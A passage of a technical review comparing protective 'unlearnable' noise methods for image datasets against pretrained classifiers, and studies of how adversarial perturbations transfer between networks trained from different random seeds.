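REM may benefit most because its surrogate trains against adversarial perturbations, which makes learning harder. A randomly initialized surrogate may therefore never learn much of the real content that the noise has to compete with, while ImageNet weights would provide that content from the start. This is only a guess, and the same argument should also apply to EMN to some extent.

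The differences between methods are larger than most of the differences between surrogates. On CIFAR-100, BAIT with a random surrogate allowed 22.83% accuracy, while the best of the three older methods allowed 34.30% with matching weights. Li and colleagues report that BAIT with a random surrogate also beat the older methods on CIFAR-10, so its accuracy there should be below GUE's 23.17%. LSP, which uses no surrogate, allowed 54.20% on CIFAR-10, less than EMN, TUE or REM with matching weights.

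*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) goes further by using only linear classifiers to compute noise meant for deep networks. A linear classifier has no hidden layers whose weights could match those of the target. Part of the motivation is to save computing time, since REM takes more than 15 GPU hours to produce noise for CIFAR-10.

These results suggest that the noise's objective matters more than the surrogate's starting weights. However, BAIT also differs from EMN in using a generator, a curriculum and one shared pattern per class, so the comparison doesn't isolate the objective. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 35.75% with only stage 1 of the curriculum to 20.77% with all three stages, though part of that drop could come from the additional epochs. A better test would put the real label back into BAIT's outer loss and keep everything else the same. If accuracy then rose to EMN's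 level, BAIT's advantage would come from using the wrong class as the target.

### Targets pretrained on other data

Li and colleagues also varied the target's pretraining data. They always computed the BAIT noise on an ImageNet surrogate, while the older methods apparently kept their usual surrogates. The ImageNet rows come from the paper's other experiments with the same network.

| Protected data | Target pretrained on | BAIT | GUE | LSP | REM | TUE | EMN |
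|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 14.40 | 23.17 | 54.20 | 74.46 | 82.72 | 61.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 20.58 | 27.05 | 60.64 | 60.88 | 82.26 | 48.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.75 | 15.55 | 38.53 | 37.91 | 49.00 | 28.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 20.77 | 54.09 | 36.98 | 55.22 | 55.20 | 55.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 22.89 | 66.93 | 35.08 | 24.77 | 61.05 | 33.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 11.21 | 59.10 | 26.14 | 16.77 | 62.18 | 62.57 |
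| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 11.27 | 29.35 | 26.73 | 70.43 | 12.80 | 19.13 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 17.49 | 24.14 | 47.71 | 64.42 | 19.47 | 28.75 |

Accuracy is lowest under BAIT in every row. When BAIT protects CIFAR-10, accuracy is about 6 points higher with CIFAR-100 weights than with ImageNet weights. This could be a small case of overfitting to the surrogate's weights, or the CIFAR-100 weights may make this kind of noise less effective. Accuracy under LSP noise also rises, from 54.20% to 60.64%, and LSP can't have overfitted to any surrogate. The CIFAR-100 weights don't weaken all noise, since accuracy under EMN and REM falls by about 13 points.

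The SVHN weights give the clearest evidence that the target's existing features matter. A network trained to read house numbers presumably has few features for telling cats from trucks. On protected CIFAR-10 data, all six kinds of noise work better against SVHN weights than against CIFAR-100 weights, by 11 to 33 points. TUE, which was nearly useless against photographic pretraining, limits the SVHN-pretrained target to 49.00% accuracy.

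The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On CIFAR-100, a target that starts from SVHN weights reaches 62.57% accuracy despite EMN noise, nearly twice the accuracy with CIFAR-10 weights and higher than with ImageNet weights. TUE also protects CIFAR-100 slightly less well against SVHN weights. On SVHN, REM noise allows more than 60% accuracy even though the target was pretrained on photographs. The target's features therefore can't be the only factor. Some of the differences may come from how accurate each target would be after training on clean data, which the comparison doesn't include.

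Li and colleagues also ran a test with no overlap between the pretraining data and the protected data. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes and protected 100 different classes with noise optimised on CIFAR-10. The fine-tuned model reached 24.22% accuracy with BAIT noise and 37.72% with GUE, the next best method. On a collection of flower photographs, where the target had ordinary ImageNet weights, accuracy was 24.91% with BAIT and 43.91% with REM, the next best. BAIT noise can therefore remain effective after a change of dataset as well as a change of weights, though the target's accuracy was well above chance in both tests.

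### Harder conditions for BAIT

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, were harder to stop from learning than convolutional networks. Li and colleagues computed noise on a ResNet-18 and tested it on three pretrained transformers. TUE noise left accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 90%, and GUE noise left accuracy on CIFAR-100 above 80%. BAIT still did clearly better than the older methods. Li and colleagues attribute the transformers' resistance to richer pretrained knowledge, but transformers also process the noise differently from a ResNet, and these tests don't separate the two explanations.

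Strong JPEG compression removes most of BAIT's protection. Accuracy was 20.41% at quality 30 and 27.48% at quality 20, but it reached 68.08% at quality 10, compared with 73.95% for a network trained on clean images compressed to the same quality. Li and colleagues note that compression this strong visibly damages the images. A trainer who only wants a working classifier may accept that damage, since accuracy without compression is 14.40%.

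The shared pattern could also be a weakness. Li and colleagues tried JPEG compression and three defences that cut out or mix parts of training images, none of which targets a pattern common to a whole class. Wang and colleagues mention a defence called orthogonal projection, which isolates and suppresses the influence of the perturbations during training. One pattern repeated across 5,000 photographs ought to be fairly easy for this kind of method to suppress.

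The protection also depends heavily on how much of the training data contains the noise. Li and colleagues perturbed only part of CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on the mixture. The table shows their results.

| Share of images with BAIT noise | Accuracy when training on all images | Accuracy when training on the clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.06 | 83.13 |
| 50% | 81.11 | 80.02 |
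| 90% | 71.88 | 67.57 |
| 100% | 14.40 | none left |

When 90% of the images were protected, training on only the 5,000 clean ones gave 67.57% accuracy. Adding the 45,000 protected images raised this by only 4.31 points with BAIT noise, compared with 9.71 points with EMN noise. BAIT therefore makes the protected images nearly useless to the trainer, but it hardly harms the model if the trainer can get clean images of the same classes elsewhere. For someone who wants to protect a few photographs, the effect on the trainer's model would be much smaller than the 14.40% figure suggests.

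BAIT is also less dependable outside classification. In a test on segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, its noise cut the score for aeroplanes from 80.9 to 40.0, but the score for bicycles rose from 35.6 to 49.0.

There is little evidence from other groups. The experiments of Wang and colleagues come closest to checking the results of Li and colleagues. For randomly initialized ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured accuracies of 18.47%, 17.25% and 13.62% under EMN, REM and GUE noise, each within about 2 points of the figure from Li and colleagues.

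The agreement is much weaker for ImageNet weights. Wang and colleagues found 65.19% for EMN, 50.42% for REM and 55.29% for GUE, so REM was the best of the three in their tests but the worst in Li and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues froze the early layers of their pretrained targets, which could explain the different order. The training recipes probably differed too, since Li and colleagues' clean baseline of 84.10% is lower than any that Wang and colleagues report for a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, even with half of its blocks frozen. Both groups found that existing noise loses much of its effect on pretrained networks. Wang and colleagues did not include BAIT among the seven methods they compared with their own, so its results still come from a single group.

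## Frozen early layers as a filter

Freezing the early blocks of a pretrained network weakens protective noise far more than freezing the late ones. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of noise and varied which blocks they froze. With autoregressive noise, accuracy was 12.41% when they froze blocks 3 and 4, and 79.27% when they froze blocks 1 and 2. Retained protection, measured against the clean baselines, fell from 97% to 14%.

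The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent for some of their combinations. NTGA computes noise on an idealised average of many networks, and SHR combines synthetic noise with an objective that makes the noise more robust.

| Frozen blocks | Clean images | EMN | NTGA | REM | AR | SHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40 | 18.47 | 11.83 | 17.25 | 13.91 | 12.06 |
| 3 and 4 | 93.42 | 43.15 | 14.57 | 24.83 | 12.41 | 13.96 |
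| 4 | 94.11 | 42.26 | 26.39 | 29.87 | 14.33 | 14.72 |
| 2 | 95.37 | 49.74 | 24.55 | 29.91 | 14.59 | 22.14 |
| 1 | 95.21 | 55.48 | 29.34 | 29.38 | 33.61 | 30.52 |
| 1 and 2 | 90.54 | 64.93 | 67.12 | 45.76 | 79.27 | 43.19 |

The number of trainable weights can't explain this. Blocks 1 and 2 hold only about 6% of the convolutional weights in the four blocks. A target that could train just that 6% learned almost nothing useful from the AR images, while one that could train the other 94% learned a good deal.

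Freezing only one of the two early blocks does not give the full protection against AR noise. Accuracy under the noise was 14.59% with block 2 frozen and 33.61% with block 1 frozen, so the noise seems to keep most of its effect when one early block is trainable.

Wang and colleagues describe the first row of the table as training from scratch, and its five noise figures are identical to those they report elsewhere for networks with random starting weights. The targets in every other row have pretrained weights as well as frozen blocks, so the first row cannot serve as a control for freezing alone. The missing control is a pretrained target with nothing frozen.

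The row with only block 4 frozen is the nearest substitute, since its early layers are pretrained but trainable. Under AR noise, its accuracy is 14.33%, almost the same as when training from scratch, so pretrained weights alone seem to have little effect on AR noise. Under EMN, accuracy rises from 18.47% to 42.26%, so much of EMN's failure probably comes from the pretrained weights themselves.

Li and colleagues froze one block at a time in a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights and compared each result with a control, the same network fully trainable. Freezing block 1 or 2 raised accuracy under several kinds of noise, while freezing block 3 or 4 lowered it. With block 1 frozen, accuracy rose especially under GUE noise, but BAIT stayed relatively effective. They infer that GUE noise mainly disrupts early features, which it can't do if those features are fixed.

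They also replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, step by step, until the whole network was random, and accuracy under noise fell steadily as they did. So pretrained features and freezing both affect accuracy, and their relative importance depends on the noise.

### How the noise might disappear

Wang and colleagues think that frozen early layers act as a filter that passes image content on and suppresses the noise. Their first piece of evidence compares the features that a layer l computes from a clean image x with those it computes from the perturbed image x + δ:

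S_l = ⟨f_l(x), f_l(x + δ)⟩ / (‖f_l(x)‖ · ‖f_l(x + δ)‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It fell markedly with depth in a network trained from scratch, but in a pretrained network with frozen early layers it stayed above 0.98 through the first two blocks and remained high after them.

Early layers can amplify noise relative to the image even when the similarity is 0.98. Suppose an image's values have a typical size of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise that changes each value by 8/255 is then about 6% of the image's size before it enters the network. Two feature vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.98 differ by 20% of that length, so the noise could have become about three times as large relative to the image.

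The second measure, the perturbation transfer rate, is more direct:

PTR = ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖

Here Φ is the part of the network up to the given layer. The rate rose steadily with depth in the network trained from scratch. It was much lower in the pretrained network from the first layers onward, so the noise was apparently much weaker when it reached the trainable layers.

However, the early layers of the first network had trained on the noise and could learn to amplify it, which frozen layers can't do whatever their weights. A useful control would be to freeze blocks 1 and 2 at random weights and train the rest. If the noise also failed there, the failure would have little to do with what the layers had learned from photographs.

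To explain why pretrained layers in particular would suppress noise, Wang and colleagues use a first-order expansion, which treats the early layers as linear for small changes:

Φ(x + δ) ≈ Φ(x) + J(x)δ

The matrix J(x) describes how each feature responds to a small change in each pixel value, so noise δ shifts the features by roughly ‖J(x)δ‖. The size of the shift depends on the noise's pattern as well as its strength. For example, if a filter averages three neighbouring pixels, adding 0.03 to every pixel raises its output by 0.03. If the noise instead alternates between +0.03 and −0.03, most of it cancels, and the output changes by only 0.01.

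The alternating pattern has a high spatial frequency, meaning that it changes over short distances, and the uniform one has the lowest possible frequency. Wang and colleagues measured the power P of images and noise at each frequency f and took the ratio:

R(f) = log₂(P_δ(f) / P_x(f))

A value of −3 means that the noise has an eighth of the image's power at that frequency. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, while the noise had less power there and relatively more at middle and high frequencies. The paper concludes that early layers trained on photographs respond mainly to low frequencies and therefore barely respond to the noise.

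The spectra alone don't establish this, because early layers aren't simple averaging filters. As Li and colleagues note, they typically also encode edges and textures, and an edge-detecting filter responds to sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. LSP noise is also hard to explain this way. Its patches of uniform colour should give it plenty of power at low frequencies, yet it too lost much of its effect on ImageNet weights, even when every layer was trainable.

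Results with JPEG compression, which mostly discards fine detail, give the frequency explanation some indirect support. GUE noise lost most of its protection under light compression and was also the noise most clearly weakened by freezing the first block, while BAIT held up well in both tests.

### Early layers trained to recognise classes

If early layers filter out noise because they have learned to extract meaningful content, making them better at this should weaken the noise further. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method they call SF-Pretrain (semantic-focused pretraining). During pretraining, they attach a small extra classifier to each of several early layers and add its loss to the usual one:

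L_SF = L_task + λ · Σₖ L_CE⁽ᵏ⁾

L_task is the loss of the whole network and L_CE⁽ᵏ⁾ is the loss of the k-th extra classifier. A larger λ pushes the early layers harder to produce features that already separate the classes. The pretrained network then serves as an ordinary starting point for the target.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different values of λ. The results for λ = 3 match those for a target pretrained on CIFAR-100, so all of these networks were presumably pretrained on the same data. SSC is the protective method that Wang and colleagues propose.

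| Noise | Standard pretraining | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 | λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMN | 57.71 | 66.47 | 72.04 | 74.36 | 80.57 |
| NTGA | 61.33 | 68.92 | 69.66 | 75.09 | 77.23 |
| REM | 52.48 | 54.15 | 56.23 | 63.74 | 66.78 |
| AR | 53.65 | 63.88 | 66.91 | 72.41 | 73.12 |
| SHR | 49.82 | 53.50 | 60.55 | 67.65 | 69.84 |
| SSC | 38.27 | 44.95 | 47.17 | 52.40 | 55.29 |

Accuracy rises at every step for every kind of noise. Such a regular pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, although each column probably depends on a single pretrained network.

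The filter explanation predicts this result, but it could also arise another way. In the simple model of a pretrained network's head start, real content and noise contribute to the score in the ratio r² to s², where r and s are their signal strengths. A filter lowers s, but early layers that already separate the classes could instead raise r, so that the target learns the content sooner while the noise passes through as before. Measuring the perturbation transfer rate at each λ would help distinguish the two, because only a filter should lower that rate.

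Wang and colleagues' visualizations of first-layer responses don't fit the filter explanation very well. In a network with SF-Pretrain weights, noise from older methods produced stronger responses away from the object than SSC noise did. If weak transmission were the only problem, the most effective noise should produce the strongest response. Wang and colleagues suggest that frozen layers may attenuate extreme responses and that SSC works because its responses follow the outlines of objects. If so, resemblance to image content matters more than the strength of the first-layer signal.

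### Noise made without a network

AR noise is the most informative case for the question of overfitting, because it is made without a network. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) generate it with a fixed rule. They fill the first two rows and columns of a grid with random numbers, then slide a 3-by-3 window across the grid, setting the last value in each window to a weighted sum of the other eight. They then discard the random border and scale the pattern to the allowed magnitude.

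Each class has its own weights for each colour channel, found by a random search that rejects sets too similar to earlier ones. Two cat photographs get different patterns because the random borders differ, but both patterns are generated with the same weights. The method uses no training data. The same ten sets of weights limited the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to 11.75% on CIFAR-10 and 6.77% on SVHN.

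A one-dimensional example shows why a convolutional network can learn such noise so easily. Suppose each number in the cat noise is half the sum of the previous two, so a sequence that starts with 4 and 2 continues 3, 2.5, 2.75. A filter with weights 0.5, 0.5 and −1 gives exactly zero at every position. In the dog noise, each number is 1.5 times the previous number minus half of the one before it, which gives 4, 2, 1, 0.5. The cat filter gives 2 at the first position of this sequence, so a zero response identifies the cat noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used filters of this kind to construct by hand a three-layer network that classifies the noise perfectly.

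AR noise is generated without a surrogate model, so it can't overfit to a surrogate's parameters. Yet it allowed the highest accuracy of the five kinds of noise when blocks 1 and 2 were frozen. Noise can therefore fail on a target with frozen pretrained layers even when it hasn't overfit to a surrogate's parameters.

This doesn't rule out overfitting as another cause in the cross-weight test, where noise fitted to one set of ImageNet weights was less effective on others. But AR noise gives some idea of how much results vary with the target alone, because it isn't fitted to a surrogate. When Wang and colleagues protected Tiny-ImageNet with AR noise, accuracy was 43.58% for a target with CIFAR-100 weights and 60.77% for one with ImageNet weights. That 17-point gap is about as large as the smallest rise in the cross-weight test.

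The difference is in the same direction on CIFAR-10, with 53.65% for CIFAR-100 weights and 64.05% for ImageNet weights. The noise fitted to ImageNet weights showed the reverse, so its loss on the CIFAR-100 target still seems to come from some kind of fit to the surrogate.

The results for AR noise also suggest a simpler reason for the effect of freezing. As with the weight-aware noise, a trainable early block can learn to detect the pattern, but a frozen one can't. This would explain why one trainable early block largely preserved the effect of AR noise, without assuming that frozen layers selectively respond to meaningful content.

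Tests with weaker noise support the same conclusion. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues halved the strength of the noise and trained networks from scratch, accuracy rose only from 11.75% to 14.28% for AR, but from 26.94% to 48.07% for EMN. If frozen layers only made all noise fainter, AR should survive better than EMN, but it did worse. The frozen layers must therefore either remove nearly all of the AR noise or scramble the relations between neighbouring pixels that distinguish one class's noise from another's.

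The AR noise differed slightly between the two sets of experiments. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues limited its overall size, which for a CIFAR image means a typical change of 4.6/255 per value, while Wang and colleagues limited the change in any single value to 8/255. Rescaling the noise to meet the second limit leaves the autoregressive rule intact, but cutting off the largest values would break it in places. The change evidently did little to weaken the noise, since AR still held networks trained from scratch to 13.91% accuracy.

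Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) separately tested a pretrained target in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*. They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and measured 57.95% accuracy under AR noise, 55.32% under NTGA and 30.76% under EMN, so AR lost much of its protection in their test too. Their EMN result is far below the 57.54% that Li and colleagues found for a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, so the exact ranking may not be reliable.

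One-Pixel Shortcut, which changes a single pixel in each image, held accuracy to 32.21%. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that noise must resemble natural images, because a single altered pixel spreads its power evenly over all frequencies and looks nothing like natural content. However, the method can change that pixel by much more than 8/255, so the comparison with the other methods is unequal.

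### An average over random networks

Another way to avoid overfitting to one network is to compute the noise on an average of many. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, do this for infinitely many networks at once. Their method, NTGA, relies on a mathematical result about extremely wide networks, whose average behaviour during training depends only on a measure of similarity between images:

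k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E_θ[∇_θ f(xᵢ; θ) · ∇_θ f(xⱼ; θ)]

The gradient ∇_θ f lists how the output for an image responds to each weight. If two images have similar gradients, a training step that raises the output for one also raises it for the other. The symbol E_θ stands for an average over random starting weights. In the limit of infinite width, this similarity stays constant during training, which gives a formula for the average prediction on clean validation images V after training on perturbed images D for a time t:

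f̄ = K_VD · K_DD⁻¹ · (I − e^(−ηK_DD·t)) · Y

The matrices K contain the similarities between images, I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and Y contains the training labels. For example, suppose the only training image is a photograph of a cat with label 1. Its similarity is 1 with itself and 0.8 with a clean validation photograph of another cat. After long training, the average prediction is 1 for the training photograph and 0.8 for the validation photograph. If a perturbation lowers the similarity between the two photographs to 0.1, the validation prediction falls to 0.1, while the training prediction stays at 1. NTGA searches for perturbations that make the validation predictions as wrong as possible, without needing the weights of any particular network.

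The noise transferred well to new random weights. Yuan and Wu found that it cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 91.92% to 33.29% at the best of the training times they tried. An older method that computes noise on one network with fixed weights left accuracy at 89.54%. The two methods also differ in other ways, so averaging may not explain the whole gap.

NTGA averages over random starting weights, but its noise still didn't protect data against networks with frozen pretrained layers. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, networks trained from scratch on the NTGA-perturbed data reached 11.83% accuracy, while those with blocks 1 and 2 frozen reached 67.12%. The noise can't have been fitted to one network's parameter values, because the method never used them. It may still be fitted to the way randomly initialised networks learn, and pretrained networks with frozen layers are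 well outside that group.

NTGA could also provide a clean test of the frequency explanation. Yuan and Wu report that small values of the time t give simpler, lower-frequency noise. An experimenter could generate noise at several values of t and train the same target, with its early layers frozen, on each version. If frozen layers mainly remove high frequencies, the noise from small values of t should keep more of its effect.

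### Shallow Semantic Camouflage

Wang and colleagues designed Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC) to get noise past frozen early layers. It compares the early features of a surrogate and a frozen reference network using Gram matrices. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels responds together, by multiplying their values at each position and summing over the image. Suppose an edge channel has the values 1, 0, 2 at three positions and a colour channel has 1, 1, 0. The entry for the pair is 1×1 + 0×1 + 2×0 = 1, and the entries for each channel with itself are 5 and 2. Shuffling the positions in the same way for both channels leaves the matrix unchanged, so it describes texture but not layout.

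The Gram term measures how far the surrogate's early features for a perturbed image differ from the reference network's early features for the clean image:

R_sem = average of ‖Gram(g_s(x + δ)) − Gram(g_ref(x))‖² over the batch

Here g_s and g_ref are the early layers of the surrogate and the reference network. The algorithm runs four steps on each batch of images.

1. It saves the surrogate's current weights.
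2. It trains the surrogate on the perturbed images for K steps, lowering the classification loss plus μ · R_sem, where μ sets the strength of the Gram term.
3. It holds the resulting weights fixed and adjusts the noise to lower the classification loss, within the budget of 8/255.
4. It restores the saved weights.

Wang and colleagues describe this as aligning the noise with the features of natural images, but the Gram term appears only in step 2, where the noise is fixed. The term trains the surrogate's early layers to give a perturbed image the same channel statistics as a clean one, in effect training them to ignore the noise. The noise in step 3 then has to lower the loss despite those layers. SSC may thus be a softer version of freezing the surrogate's first block, which also produced the strongest weight-aware noise.

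Because step 4 restores the surrogate's saved weights after every batch, the surrogate never moves more than K steps from its initial weights. Those initial weights could matter a good deal, but the algorithm doesn't specify whether they are random or pretrained.

The table compares SSC with EMN and with the best of the seven older methods in each case. The targets with pretrained weights have frozen early layers.

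| Protected data | Target's starting weights | EMN | Best older method | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 18.47 | 11.83 (NTGA) | 12.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 65.19 | 46.88 (SHR) | 32.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 53.63 | 32.75 (REM) | 22.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.71 | 49.82 (SHR) | 38.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 64.27 | 40.66 (REM) | 24.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 56.51 | 27.35 (SHR) | 15.24 |
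| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 68.09 | 49.88 (SHR) | 30.17 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet | 57.18 | 49.35 (REM) | 31.56 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 58.93 | 31.44 (REM) | 26.19 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 55.34 | 43.79 (REM) | 27.52 |

SSC gives the lowest accuracy for every pretrained target, by margins of 5 to 20 points, although accuracy stays well above chance. It also transfers to other architectures with ImageNet weights. With noise from a ResNet-18 surrogate, CIFAR-10 accuracy is 35.44% for a ResNet-50, 27.95% for a DenseNet-121 and 42.17% for a VGG-11, again lower than with any of the older methods.

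It isn't certain which layers were frozen in these tests. Wang and colleagues say that their default freezes the first convolutional layer and block 1, because this gave the highest accuracy in their freezing experiments. In fact accuracy was highest with blocks 1 and 2 frozen, and the default results look much more like that setting:

| Noise | Block 1 frozen | Blocks 1 and 2 frozen | Default setting |
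|---|---|---|---|
| EMN | 55.48 | 64.93 | 65.19 |
| NTGA | 29.34 | 67.12 | 66.77 |
| REM | 29.38 | 45.76 | 50.42 |
| AR | 33.61 | 79.27 | 64.05 |
| SHR | 30.52 | 43.19 | 46.88 |

The default may have frozen both blocks, which would leave only the AR result unexplained. Alternatively, the earlier experiments may have frozen block 1 but left the first convolutional layer trainable. In that case, this one small layer would raise accuracy under NTGA noise by 37 points.

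The uncertainty hardly affects the comparison between SSC and the older methods, which were all tested on the same targets. It matters more for the comparison with the weight-aware noise, where accuracy was about 28% on matching ImageNet weights and at least 45% on other weights. With SSC, accuracy was 32.96% on ImageNet weights and 38.27% on CIFAR-100 weights. If the frozen layers were the same, SSC protects less well on matching weights, by about 5 points, but better on the CIFAR-100 target, by at least 6.7 points, so much of the protection lost when weights differ is avoidable.

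It is less clear why SSC works better, because it differs from EMN both in repeatedly resetting the surrogate and in using the Gram term. Running SSC with μ = 0 would isolate the effect of the Gram term. Changing the reference network would be just as informative, because matching Gram matrices entry by entry ties the surrogate's channels to one particular network's channels. If noise made with a CIFAR-100 reference worked best on CIFAR-100 targets, SSC would still be fitting the noise to particular pretrained features, though less tightly.

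## Classifiers trained from different random seeds

Adversarial perturbations vary widely in how well they transfer from a surrogate to a target with the same architecture, training data and recipe but a different random seed. In experiments, the transfer rate (the share of surrogate-fooling perturbations that also fool the target) has ranged from under 2% to 98%.

If changing the seed alone can make a perturbation fail, that may be enough to explain why the V1-fitted noise did poorly on other weights in the cross-weight test. The comparison isn't exact, because the target models in seed experiments have already finished training.

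### The cost of a new seed

The 2013 paper that first described adversarial perturbations in neural networks found that they transferred between models with different layers or training settings. A separate test found transfer between models trained on different data, but neither test isolated the effect of the random seed.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) came closer in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* by training two copies of Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, with different starting weights and a different order of training images. They perturbed 1,000 test photographs by up to 16/255, twice the usual budget, and counted only the perturbations that fooled the surrogate. For comparison, they trained an Inception v3 with a different activation function (the rule that each unit applies to its input) and an Inception v4. The table gives transfer rates in per cent from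 one of the Inception v3 copies.

| Attack | Other copy of Inception v3 | Different activation function | Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (the fast gradient sign method) | 56 | 58 | 47 |
| 20 small steps | 46 | 45 | 33 |
| 20 small steps towards the least likely class | 13 | 13 | 9 |

Retraining the same network from a different random seed accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. The one-step attack's success rate falls from 100% on the surrogate to 56% on the retrained network, and switching to a different architecture lowers it by only another 9 points.

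The attack that worked best on the surrogate transferred worst. Taking 20 steps towards the least likely class fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time, but only 13% of those perturbations fooled the twin. Kurakin and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that attacks with many steps "overfit to specific network parameters". Wang and colleagues gave the same explanation for their weight-aware noise a decade later.

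Later results suggest that the number of steps is unlikely to be the cause. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, trained ten copies of several networks from different seeds and used each copy in turn as the surrogate for the other nine, which gives 90 pairs per network. One of their attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes 40 small steps and stays within 8/255 of the original image. Two others, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, search for the smallest change that alters the surrogate's prediction. The Carlini-Wagner attack also has a setting, κ, that makes it continue past the point where the prediction changes.

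The table gives average transfer rates on CIFAR-10. The second column is the Euclidean length of the ResNet-18 perturbations, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Length of perturbation | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 with normalisation layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.41 | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.18 | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 0.99 | 82.9% | 86.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.41 | 5.5% | 5.3% |

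A 40-step attack can therefore transfer very well, at least on CIFAR-10. Transfer between architectures was much lower on ImageNet in the same study, which may explain part of the gap with the Inception results. The rows differ in how far the attack pushes an image past the surrogate's decision boundary, the point at which the surrogate's answer changes.

Suppose the correct class leads by 1 point in both the surrogate and the target, and any perturbation shifts the target's scores 80% as far as the surrogate's. A perturbation that stops just past the surrogate's boundary shifts the surrogate's scores by 1.05 and the target's by 0.84, so the target still classifies the input correctly. A perturbation that shifts the surrogate's scores by 5 shifts the target's by 4 and succeeds. The networks are equally similar in both cases. A low transfer rate on its own is therefore weak evidence of overfitting,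 because it may only mean that the attack stopped early.

When Kurakin and colleagues raised their perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of perturbations that fooled the surrogate rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the twin rose by more than 20%.

Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that initialisation has no significant effect on transfer, because transfer rates hardly varied between pairs of seeds. For PGD on ResNet-18, the standard deviation was 1.1 points. This shows that no seed makes an unusually good surrogate or an unusually resistant target, but many perturbations can still fail when only the seed changes. PGD perturbations transferred between plain VGG-11s only 58.6% of the time, so about four in ten stopped working.

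The training recipe made a larger difference than the choice of seed. When Ravikumar and colleagues switched from ordinary gradient descent to Adam, an optimiser that rescales every weight's update, PGD transfer rose from 89.9% to 98.2% for ResNet-18 but fell from 83.0% to 49.1% for VGG-11 with normalisation layers. Adam therefore does not always make networks more alike. V2 weights trained with a new recipe could differ from V1 by more than a new seed would explain.

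### Stable averages, unstable images

The average transfer rate can stay steady even when the images that transfer change a lot. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 102 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights. Two copies served as surrogates and 100 as targets. They used identical attack settings to compute 100 perturbations for each of 100 images on each surrogate, then checked whether matching perturbations from the two surrogates had the same outcome on each target.

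The two perturbations had the same outcome 80% of the time, mostly because neither worked. When Katzir and Elovici left out the perturbations that never fooled a target, agreement fell to 27%. It fell to 14% when they counted a success only if the target gave the same wrong answer as the surrogate.

The 27% makes more sense as the share of cases in which both perturbations worked, out of those in which at least one did, than as an ordinary agreement rate. Two surrogates with equal success rates would agree at least half the time by chance. On that reading, both perturbations worked in about 7% of all cases and exactly one worked in 20%. Unrelated perturbations with the same average success rate would both have worked in about 3% of cases. The surrogates therefore had something in common, but the choice of seed still determined most of the individual successes.

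Whether a perturbation will fool a given target can sometimes be predicted. With PGD on Adam-trained ResNet-18s, predicting that it will transfer is correct 98% of the time. Katzir and Elovici conclude that nobody can make such predictions, even with full knowledge of the target's architecture, training data and algorithm. This is too strong as a general claim, because their attack moves along the surrogate's decision boundary and its perturbations end up very close to that boundary, where small differences between networks matter most. Still, someone with only one portrait to protect needs the perturbation to work on that image, and a high average success rate doesn't guarantee that it will.

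Another of their experiments shows how much the target itself matters. They computed perturbations for handwritten digits on a small convolutional network. Only 8% worked on 100 networks of the same design with other seeds, but 74% worked on 100 random forests, which classify by the votes of many decision trees and have no layers or weights to share with the surrogate. Closeness to the surrogate can't explain that result, so the random forests were presumably just much easier to fool, which is the reverse of the "tougher target" reading of the cross-weight test.

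### Alignment after one training step

Networks with different starting weights can become vulnerable to similar perturbations before they have learned anything useful. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) trained pairs of networks to tell cats from dogs and measured the angle between their adversarial perturbations after every training step. The angle was nearly 90° at the start, as expected for two random directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values. After one step with Adam it was below 40°, although both networks still performed at chance and had been trained on different images.

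BenShmuel attributes this alignment to the first weight updates, which pointed in similar directions in both networks and could outweigh the random starting weights if the step was large enough. The measurement ignores sign, so it also counts opposite perturbations as aligned, even though an opposite perturbation would help the target. Still, some alignment between seeds may come from the mechanics of training rather than from learned features.

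### More features than dimensions

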